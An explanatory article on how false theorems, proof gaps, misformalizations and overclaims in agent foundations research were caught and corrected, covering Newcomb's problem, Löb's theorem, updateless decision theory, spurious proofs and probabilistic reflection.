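# How errors and overclaims in formal agent foundations research have been caught and corrected

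## What agent foundations results are and how they can be wrong

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealized agents, which hold beliefs, pursue goals and choose actions. It leaves out the details of any particular brain or machine. Researchers study situations where the usual model of a rational agent breaks down, such as when an agent faces someone who has already predicted its choice, or must decide how far to trust a program that reasons the way it does. A typical result consists of a definition and a theorem about whatever satisfies it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research programme for the sake of AI safety in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone could not justify confidence in a machine smarter than its builders, who would also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well outside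 the tests. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, placed the work somewhere between mathematics and science, because researchers want to understand a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means and are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and from two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown pessimistic that significant results would arrive in time, given the pace of AI progress. Other people pursue related programmes. Arb Research's 2025 survey of technical AI safety lists John Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat under the theory of concepts and Vanessa Kosoy under a mathematical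 theory of intelligent agents. The community is small, and Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* estimated that about 35 people would attend the field's conference in March 2026. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, observed that none of the academic disciplines the work touches had fully evaluated it, so readers have often found its mistakes outside journals. Mistakes can also carry over into later papers that build on earlier ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for instance, relies on reflective oracles, a device from 2015, to model agents that are part of the world they predict.

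### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised this puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor who is almost always right has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

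An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes only the closed box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05 percent. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can no longer change what is in the closed box. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, the closed box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more than that, whatever *p* is.

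Both calculations are correct. The dispute is over whether the states in the table used to compute expected utility must be causally or probabilistically independent of the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that the states must be independent of the acts. Whether the million is present is causally independent of the player's choice, but not probabilistically independent of it. Causal decision theory counts only causal dependence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), defends the two-box answer and treats the problem as a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory. Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the matter.

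Agent foundations researchers care about a version of the problem without a mysterious predictor. Soares and Fallenstein considered a deterministic program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player using causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, even though the two moves must match. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for this logical link, but they admitted that nobody knew how to define it. It was unclear, for example, whether the same algorithm in another programming language would count as a copy, or whether a program that makes the same move 98 percent of the time would. Much of the field's later work concerns functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the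 function it computes, everywhere that function is computed. Rice and Manheim pointed out that academic philosophers still mostly compare the causal and evidential theories.

### Löb's theorem

The second piece of background comes from logic. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. "PA ⊢ φ" means that a proof of the sentence φ from those axioms exists. Since a proof is a finite string of symbols, one can encode it as a number, and the claim "some number encodes a PA proof of φ" is then itself a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write that sentence □φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the theorem in this form:

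If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words: if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA already proves φ.

For example, let φ be "0 = 1". PA refutes φ, so □φ → φ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

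Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then PA stays consistent when "not φ" is added as an axiom. The enlarged system proves "not φ", so by the implication it also proves that φ has no PA proof. But φ has no PA proof exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the system proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this kind.

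The hypothesis is easy to misread. Levine stresses that it concerns what PA proves about itself, not what people believe about PA from outside. A mathematician may be certain that everything PA proves is true, but PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove in general that an equally strong successor reasons soundly, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

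### Logical uncertainty

Under ordinary probability theory, a reasoner who gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1 can't be uncertain about any sentence those axioms prove or refute. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, so their conjunction also has probability 1. That conjunction implies the theorem, so the theorem has probability 1 too, however long its shortest proof. A refutable sentence gets probability 0 because its negation is provable.

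*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of a bet on the 50th digit of π before anyone has calculated it. The 50th decimal digit is 0, but someone who hadn't looked it up might sensibly pay ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7. The ordinary theory values that ticket at nothing, because "the digit is 7" contradicts the axioms. Philosophers call a reasoner who sees every consequence of its beliefs logically omniscient. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* describes poor understanding of agents that are not logically omniscient as perhaps the largest obstacle to a formal theory of reliable general-purpose agents.

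Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle compute or prove. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated it with a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

Relaxing the ordinary rules of probability is difficult. A reasoner that gives probability 1 to an obvious contradiction is no longer treating sentences as sentences of logic, but respecting every implication takes unlimited deductive power. The standard ideal is a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. A limited reasoner could at best approximate such a distribution, and some distributions cannot even be approximated. Soares and Fallenstein reported that Hutter and colleagues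 had defined one with desirable properties, and that Sawin and Demski had then proved that no computation can approximate it.

### Four kinds of fault

A false theorem is a stated result that a counterexample refutes. For example, a paper might state the theorem that an extra option never leaves a causal decision theorist with less money. Newcomb's problem provides a counterexample. If the theorist can take only the closed box, the predictor foresees this and puts $1,000,000 in it. When the option of taking both boxes is added, the theorist takes both. The predictor foresees this too and leaves the closed box empty, so the theorist gets only the $1,000 in the open box.

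A proof has a gap when a step does not follow as written, although the result may still be true. Suppose an author wants to show that a learning agent's total losses stay below some fixed sum. The author proves that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and concludes that the total is bounded. This does not follow, because an agent could lose a total of √*n* dollars over *n* rounds. After 10,000 rounds it would have lost $100, an average of one cent per round, and its total loss would keep growing without limit. The particular agent in the paper may still never lose more than $5, and a different argument might prove it.

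In a misformalization, the proof is correct but a definition fails to capture the intended idea. For example, a paper might define an honest agent as one that never prints a false sentence, and then prove that a certain design is honest. A program that prints nothing would satisfy this definition, as would one that misleads its users with carefully selected truths.

An overclaim is a claim that a result proves more than it does. For example, a paper might prove that a certain reasoner's probability for each provable sentence eventually exceeds 99 percent, but claim in its abstract to give machines sound judgment about unproved mathematics. The theorem sets no limit on how long "eventually" can be. A program that lists proofs one by one, and becomes certain of a sentence when it finds a proof, also satisfies the theorem, but it has no judgment about sentences it hasn't yet proved.

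These faults call for different evidence. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can confirm the Newcomb counterexample. A gap in a proof shows only that the argument fails, so the result remains open until somebody supplies a better proof or a counterexample. Misformalization is harder to settle, because when a critic produces a case that fits the definition but lacks the intended property, the author may answer that the definition was never meant to cover such cases.

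In a dispute over an overclaim, both sides can accept all the mathematics and still disagree about what the result is worth. Rice and Manheim found that people justify agent foundations research in several ways. The most modest justification is that it improves understanding of some topics relevant to safety. Another is that it should yield a theory precise enough to build at least one safe agent, and the most ambitious is that it should yield a theory precise enough to predict any agent. A theorem about a single idealized reasoner might serve the first purpose well and do almost nothing for the last. Readers of Altair's essay had a similar disagreement in the comments, which no counterexample could have settled. One asked why anyone should expect a theory to hold for future machines if it explains nothing about humans or current AI models. Another replied with a list of concepts that began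 in armchair reasoning, including Turing machines.

Correcting a false theorem can also leave an overclaim. Adding the condition that nobody predicts the agent's choice would fix the theorem about extra options, but if the abstract still has the claim that options never hurt, the paper overclaims.

### Routes of scrutiny

Forum comment threads are the quickest check. Readers volunteer and choose what to examine, so one may test an equation while ten others argue about the premise. ILIAD (2025), a conference series with its own published proceedings, says forums provide feedback within hours or days from the people most interested in a piece. But the founders of the Alignment journal, a dedicated venue for AI alignment research, wrote in their plan for it that informal work often lacks deep expert review unless it is very popular. The thread stays public under the post, but the author can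 edit the post, so a comment may refer to a sentence that is no longer there. LessWrong also runs a yearly review of older posts to find those that have best stood the test of time, according to a notice on ILIAD's 2024 conference announcement.

At workshops and among colleagues, the author usually knows the readers and can ask them about the step that seems doubtful. A listener can interrupt at the first mistake. These exchanges leave almost no record except a name in the acknowledgments. Outsiders never learn about errors that colleagues catch before publication, so no one can fairly compare this way of catching errors with the public ones.

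Moderators of preprint servers mainly decide whether a paper belongs there, and nobody is asked to check the proofs. However, arXiv keeps every dated version of a paper, so readers can compare versions and see which lemma changed. Authors may explain the change in a note or make it without comment.

A funder can also commission reviews, as one did for several MIRI papers in 2016. The funder chooses the specialists and writes the questions, and can ask directly whether a result matters for the purpose it is paying for. It then decides whether to publish the full reports, a summary or nothing.

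Journal and conference referees review papers at an editor's request, usually in confidence, and judge correctness, originality and importance together. The Alignment journal's founders complained that traditional journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature and that machine learning conferences draw on a restricted and rushed pool of reviewers. Confidentiality lets referees be frank but also makes lazy reviewing harder to notice. At many venues, the public learns only that the paper was accepted. If someone finds a mistake afterwards, the journal may print a correction, called an erratum. The founders' remedies include paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and publishing a reviewer's own abstract beside the author's. A later post in the journal's development series adds AI-written reports, which reviewers would receive only after submitting their own first assessment,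 so that the reports do not anchor their judgment.

Proof assistants such as HOL4, Coq, Agda and Lean check every step of a proof, so a human reader doesn't have to. An author must write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and anyone can rerun the check on the resulting file. If the checker is sound and the file adds no extra assumptions, this rules out false theorems and proof gaps. It protects much less against the other two faults. Levine describes a hypothetical proving tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof assistant would accept that proof, so a person still has to read the formal statement and compare it with the claim in the abstract.

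## Decision algorithms corrected in blog posts and comments, 2009 to 2012

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Wei Dai, a programmer who often wrote for LessWrong, proposed it there in the August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been slow to publish a related theory, timeless decision theory, so Dai combined ideas from the forum's discussions into an alternative. About six months later, Dai found a fault in UDT.

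### Dai's first rule

The agent in Dai's post is an algorithm S with access to its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is a program that calls S, and other programs, such as a predictor's simulation, may also call S. Returning Y on input X therefore determines the output everywhere S runs on X.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. Let E be a list of execution histories, one for each program the agent cares about, and let U(E) be the utility of that list. A function M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The agent computes

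EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for each possible output Y, and returns the one with the highest value. This version is now called UDT1.

UDT1 keeps considering possibilities that its input has ruled out. Dai illustrated this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it adds $10,000 to the AI's balance if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, an AI that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses has $100 either way. UDT1 pays even after seeing heads, when an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would keep the money.

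Dai did not explain how M works. A satisfactory M would need a theory of logical uncertainty, which the post listed as an open problem.

### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai published the correction on 19 February 2010 in "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". When discussing examples, Dai had often described UDT1 as finding the best overall strategy and then following it. But the rule as written only finds the best output for the current input. Dai had assumed that choosing outputs this way would produce the best overall strategy, and then found a case where it apparently did not.

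Someone copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Copy 1 has to work out what its own output implies about copy 2's. Suppose that returning A on input 1 implies that the algorithm also returns A on input 2. By symmetry, returning B on input 1 implies B on input 2, so both options are worth nothing. Suppose instead that A on input 1 implies B on input 2. By symmetry, B on input 1 implies A on input 2. Both options then look equally good, so copy 1 may arbitrarily choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. Neither assumption about the link between the copies leads them to different choices.

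Dai's replacement, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and compares whole input-output maps. There are four in this game:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

In McAllister's notation, M now takes a map f in place of a single input and output. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

for every map, picks the best one, f*, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). The last two maps in the table tie. Because the calculation does not use X, both copies run exactly the same one and break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the third map, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

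Some readers replied that any agent with a sensible tie-breaking rule would win this game. Dai answered that they had missed the point, since the post already gave a way to win. The question was whether an agent could find the right choice only by considering how its outputs on different inputs are logically correlated.

The fault can also occur without ties, as a later example in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows. Someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose UDT1 assigns probability *p* to choosing $10 had the coin landed the other way, regardless of what it chooses now. Then the expected payoff is 10*p* dollars for choosing $10 and 20(1 − *p*) dollars for choosing $20, so the agent chooses $10 whenever *p* is above 2/3. UDT1.1 directly compares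 maps from coin results to choices and always takes $20.

The main idea of the repair had already appeared in a comment on the 2009 post. The commenter suggested imagining that the agent's creator had unlimited time to write a lookup table with the best output for every input, and then returning the entry for X. The commenter proposed this as a way to handle a prisoner's dilemma between two AIs, not as a correction to UDT1.

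Dai claimed only limited success for UDT1.1. The fix was straightforward when all the agents had the same source code and preferences. Dai took the example as a bad sign for agents with different preferences, because if logical correlation could not coordinate two copies of one agent, it was unlikely to produce fair outcomes between agents that differed.

### An objection about mathematical intuition

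In June 2010 Tyrrell McAllister posted an essay that treated UDT agents as deontologists, and commenters discussed whether UDT1 had a bug at all. McAllister argued that UDT1 could win Dai's game if it had the right M. In his example, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 calculates that returning A earns the pair $20 and returning B earns nothing, so it returns A. Copy 2 calculates that returning B earns the pair $20, so it returns B.

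The first version of this argument also contained an error. According to one entry in McAllister's M, if copy 2 returned A, the world would follow a history in which copy 2 returns B. The conclusion still held because the correct history also has a payoff of zero. A longer comment further down the thread has the correct entry.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, called the argument cheating. One can make a UDT1 agent take any action by choosing M to suit, so the same method would "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any situation. McAllister then tried to derive M from conditions that do not mention the right answer. M should be certain which history follows from each output, the agent should receive the utility it expects, and M should correctly predict what would happen if someone changed one output and left the other alone. McAllister worked through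 the cases and found that only two functions met all the conditions, and both win.

Nesov was not persuaded. The two surviving functions disagree about which copy returns A, and nothing in the problem favours either, so a reasonable M would have no grounds for certainty. Dai was unsure that McAllister had answered Nesov, and asked whether the conditions would work in a harder game between two agents who each care only about their own payoff. Both get nothing if they choose the same option, but if they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other 5. Dai wrote that the discussion might be moot if the method could not be extended to such games. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would be enough in general.

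McAllister was right that Dai's example does not refute every UDT1 agent. Dai's argument assumes that M treats inputs 1 and 2 alike, and McAllister's M does not. But UDT1 does not specify where an asymmetric M would come from, and UDT1.1 wins without one. The fault was closest to a misformalization, since Dai meant the agent to optimize its whole strategy but wrote a rule that optimizes one output at a time. In a 2011 note, McAllister describes UDT1.1 as an improvement.

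### The five-and-ten problem

UDT1.1 still depended on the unexplained M. In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, offered a precise substitute, which Benson-Tilsen (2014) took as a starting point. In this version, the agent A knows the complete program of the universe U that contains it. A searches Peano arithmetic (PA) for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes action *a*, then the utility is *u*", and takes the action with the highest proved utility.

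Suppose the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it takes. It should obviously take the $10. But consider this sentence, which can be called σ:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The second half looks false. The following argument nevertheless seems to show that PA proves σ.

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of σ and acts on it.
2. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
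3. Its utility is then 5, so the first half of σ is true. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the $10, and in logic a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, whatever its "then" part says. Such a conditional is called vacuously true.
4. PA can follow these steps by examining the agent's code. It therefore proves that if σ is provable, σ is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves σ.
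6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything PA has proved here is true, but the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" is called spurious because the statement is true only as a result of the agent acting on it.

Step 4 has a gap. The provability of σ guarantees only that a proof exists. The agent might first find the obvious proof that taking the $10 yields 10, and act on that. An agent that searches proofs in order of length might never act on the spurious proof, so the derivation shows a possible failure without showing that any particular agent fails this way.

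Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. In 2012, a LessWrong user called orthonormal brought the problem to more readers in the series *Decision Theories*. The series describes a "naive decision theory" that tries to deduce the payoff of every available move and picks the best. In the first part, orthonormal warns that these deductions may be self-fulfilling prophecies. Orthonormal originally credited this observation to Slepnev, but edited the post after Slepnev credited Fallenstein instead.

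In the discussion that followed, orthonormal guessed that an opponent could plant something in its own source code that would lead the agent to a spurious proof. Nesov doubted this, arguing that the more an agent reads, the longer a proof about that agent has to be. Slepnev then proved on a decision theory mailing list that the trick works, and Nesov acknowledged in the original thread that orthonormal had been right.

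### Slepnev's example

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), published the proof on 25 March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent in that post receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by other means. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

The post begins with a version in which the agent receives a proof about what it does on receiving that same proof. This fails because the proof would have to contain itself, and no proof is long enough for that. Slepnev therefore replaced the proof with a short program, Q, that generates it. Let X be the sentence "if the agent, given Q's output, takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it takes any other action, the utility is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X. Since X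 and Q mention each other, each has to be written so that it can refer to the other's code, which is a standard trick in programming and logic.

If X is provable, Q will eventually find a proof, the agent will accept it and take action 1, and X will be true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of a possible 10. Q ignores every proof except a proof of X, which closes the gap in the simpler derivation. Nesov commented that an ordinary search would accept any proof, and that this one bit of "motivated skepticism" was enough to make the bad proof's conclusion true.

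Slepnev warned that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the program for the branch that pays 10, the better payoff, contains a long calculation. A proof that this branch pays 10 must follow the calculation, which makes it longer than the spurious proof, which ignores the branch. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might therefore find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead, the agent's choice would be right, but it would still rest on the spurious proof.

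The thread below the post also contains failed proofs. orthonormal asked whether a universe could fool an agent that searches for proofs itself, in order of length. A user called gRR made several attempts. Slepnev objected to the first because the agent might find a different proof earlier, the same gap described above, and later questioned a step that inferred "S is provable" from "it is provable that S is provable". gRR acknowledged two errors and changed the universe until the argument worked, then noticed that the new universe no longer matched the original problem. It would now give 5 for action 1 and nothing for any other action, whatever agent was playing, so action 1 really was the best choice.

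gRR's next attempt used a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. One step assumed that if action 1 is strictly best, no other action can also be best. Slepnev asked about a program that takes action 2 and gets 0. For that program, "if it takes action 1, it gets 1" is vacuously true, so the formal versions of both statements hold. The agent's mistake and the mistake in gRR's proof had the same source, a conditional about an action that nobody takes.

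About five years later, an anonymous commenter questioned whether Slepnev's agent was a UDT agent at all. Slepnev had called it only "UDT-ish". UDT is supposed to compare what would happen under different choices, and this agent compares only what PA can prove about them. The objection is fair as a defence of UDT in the abstract, but UDT had no other precise account of "what would happen", and conditionals provable in PA were the leading candidate. The example shows that these conditionals do not capture the intended idea, so it is also a case of misformalization.

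### Playing chicken with the universe

Some of the agents in Slepnev's earlier posts were safe from spurious proofs because they were built to "play chicken with the universe", a device Benson-Tilsen credits to Nesov. Before comparing utilities, such an agent goes through its actions one at a time and looks for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately.

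In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the universe's program that taking the $10 yields 10. Combined with σ, which says that taking the $10 yields 0, this implies that the agent does not take the $10. So if PA proved σ, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would take the $10 on finding that proof, and PA would have proved something false. If everything PA proves is true, then σ has no proof, and the agent can find the ordinary proofs and take the $10.

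This works only if the agent searches further for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about utilities. Otherwise, an agent with a limit on proof length might find a spurious proof just under the limit and miss the slightly longer proof that would trigger the rule. The rule also makes the agent's behaviour depend heavily on its axioms. An inconsistent set of axioms proves everything, including that the agent will not take the first action on its list, so the agent would take that action however harmful it was.

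Even so, Benson-Tilsen showed that for simple proof-searching agents that know the order in which they search, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that they choose well.

Excluding spurious proofs does not ensure that the remaining proofs describe what would really happen. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had conjectured informally that the lengths of proofs could help identify genuine counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers with a universe in which action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

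- If the agent takes action 1, it has found a proof that action 1 pays 10.
- PA can check that search, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the utility is 10.
- The utility can be 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Adding the chicken rule helps only if the agent checks action 2 before action 1, and that order is an arbitrary detail of the rule. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take action 1. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would find one, take action 1 and get 0. Proving that action 1 pays 10 would therefore require proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, so the agent still gets 5. If the agent checks action 2 first, an inconsistent PA would make it take action 2. Taking action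 1 then implies that PA is consistent, so PA can prove that action 1 pays 10, and the agent gets 10.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, a later criticism, also concerns an agent that takes 5 and has to imagine taking 10. The rule stops the agent from proving in advance which it will take, but doesn't define how the agent should imagine taking the other.

Another proposal, from a user called Dmytry commenting on Slepnev's post, was to always give the agent a small random chance of changing its mind. The agent then could not prove that it would avoid an action, and the spurious proofs would disappear. Slepnev replied with the example of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor runs a copy of the agent. If the copy has its own source of randomness, the agent's random changes give no evidence about the copy's choice, and the agent ends up reasoning much like a causal decision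 theorist. If the agent and its copy share a source, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copy is, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

The idea came back when researchers replaced proofs with probabilities. The probability of an outcome given an action is undefined if the action has probability zero, and unreliable if the agent almost never takes it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the same problem as spurious proofs. It describes a repair, which it compares to the chicken rule, in which the agent takes each action occasionally so that it has evidence about all of them.

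### A theorem withdrawn and restored

orthonormal's series *Decision Theories* also had to correct a result of its own in 2012. Its third part set out to formalize timeless decision theory with programs that read one another's code and reason in successively stronger versions of PA. orthonormal found a flaw in the main result and at first thought it fatal. A follow-up post withdrew the result, and a further one, later the same year, restored it with a new argument.

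That argument also had a gap, in its eighth lemma, which orthonormal did not notice until a reader supplied a fix. The fix assumes that the program makes the opposite move from the one the lemma predicts. It follows that a system called PA+3 fails to prove a certain sentence, so PA+3 must be consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. But under the same assumption PA+3 also proves that the program makes two incompatible moves, which a consistent system cannot do. orthonormal checked the fix and confirmed that it worked. The original third part stayed online with a warning at the top that its main result was flawed as written and that a fix existed.

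## Self-trust, probabilistic truth and utility indifference, 2010 to 2015

The programs in orthonormal's series read one another's code to make a single move. An agent that can rewrite itself has a harder task, because it must judge whether the new program will keep choosing well, usually without foreseeing its choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, then at Google, addressed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft from 2013. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of successors very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Before releasing the draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász and another in April 2013.

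### What an agent must prove about its successor

Suppose a program controls a dam, and its goal G is that the dam never overflows. It reasons in a theory T and takes an action *b* only if T proves "*b* → G". Now it considers handing over to a faster program that follows the same rule with a theory T′. The old program cannot list the new one's future actions and check each of them. It knows only that the new program will have found a proof in T′ before it acts. To approve the handover, it therefore needs

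T ⊢ □_T′(*b* → G) → (*b* → G), for every action *b*.

In words, T must prove that whenever T′ proves an action safe, the action is safe.

If the two programs use the same theory, then T′ is T, and Löb's theorem applies to the condition. T would then prove "*b* → G" for every *b*, including "keep the gates shut during a flood", so any theory that satisfies the condition is useless for running the dam.

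The obvious way around this is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be PA plus the axioms that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms for T₁, and let T₃ add them for T₂. A program using T₃ can approve one using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using PA. The chain ends after these three replacements, so a program using this method has to fix the number of times it can rewrite itself in advance.

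Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. The sequence is consistent but turned out to have a different fault.

### A probability in place of truth

Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to change the logic itself. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a language able to express arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, a predicate True such that "True('φ') ↔ φ" holds for every sentence φ. With such a predicate, the language would contain a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Christiano proposed that a language might still contain a symbol for the probability of its own sentences.

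Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop. By Yudkowsky's account, he, Christiano, Herreshoff and Bárász spent the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help a self-modifying agent. A version that looked as if it might work appeared a day after the workshop was due to end. The four released a draft titled "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" in March 2013.

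The draft starts with a consistent theory T in a language L, and adds a symbol P to form a larger language L′. A function P on the sentences of L′ is coherent if its values come from a probability distribution over models, that is, over structures that settle every sentence as true or false. The reflection principle links the function to the symbol. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

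*a* < P(φ) < *b* ⇒ P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

The first P is the actual function, and the P before the quoted sentence is the symbol for it in the language. So if φ has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, the function assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is between 0.2 and 0.4. The contrapositive gives a principle in the other direction, with non-strict inequalities: if P(*a* ≤ P('φ') ≤ *b*) > 0, then *a* ≤ P(φ) ≤ *b*.

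Yudkowsky illustrated the principle with the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If P(W) were below 0.3, the function would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what W states, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the function would assign probability 1 to W being false, so P(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3. The function assigns probability 1 to P(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but within that range it assigns 30 percent to P(W) being slightly below 0.3 and 70 percent to it being 0.3 or slightly above.

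The proof that such a function exists goes roughly as follows.

1. Take all the coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms of T. Each is a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence of L′. Together the points form a compact set, and it is convex because a mixture of two coherent functions is coherent.
2. For each such function P, let *f*(P) be the set of functions that describe P correctly. These give probability 1 to "*a* < P('φ') < *b*" whenever *a* < P(φ) < *b*. There is always at least one: take a model of T and let the symbol stand for P.
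3. Suppose a sequence of functions approaches P, and *a* < P(φ) < *b*. Then from some point on, the functions in the sequence also give φ a value between *a* and *b*. Any functions that describe them correctly are certain of this, so the limit of those descriptions is certain of it too, and describes P correctly.
4. A fixed-point theorem of the kind Shizuo Kakutani proved then supplies a P that belongs to *f*(P). This function describes itself.

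The third step needs strict inequalities, because a sequence can approach an endpoint from outside the interval. The sentence W shows that replacing every < with ≤ would lead to a contradiction. If P(W) were 0.3 or more, the function would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 0 to W. If P(W) were less than 0.3, the function would still assign probability 1 to W.

The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to find it. No program can calculate P, even roughly. P gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, so a program whose estimates were always off by less than one half could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have long known to be impossible.

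### What readers corrected

Yudkowsky announced the draft on LessWrong, where the thread grew to 168 comments. In one of the earliest mathematical objections, a user called tickli said that the main theorem was trivial as printed. Its reflection principle covered only the sentences of L, which never mention P, so one could satisfy it by picking a single model of T and giving every sentence probability 0 or 1. Benja Fallenstein agreed that everyone else had missed this, but found that the proof covered all of L′ and that the statement was missing only the prime mark after the L. Christiano confirmed the error and promised a new version soon.

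tickli also complained that the paper did not show how to define P in the original language, and suspected that a metalanguage, a second language for talking about the first, had slipped in unannounced. A missing prime could not answer this. The theorem gives the language a symbol that describes P almost perfectly, but someone who wants to know which function the symbol describes has to go outside the language. The complaint is about the word "definability" in the title and leaves the theorem alone.

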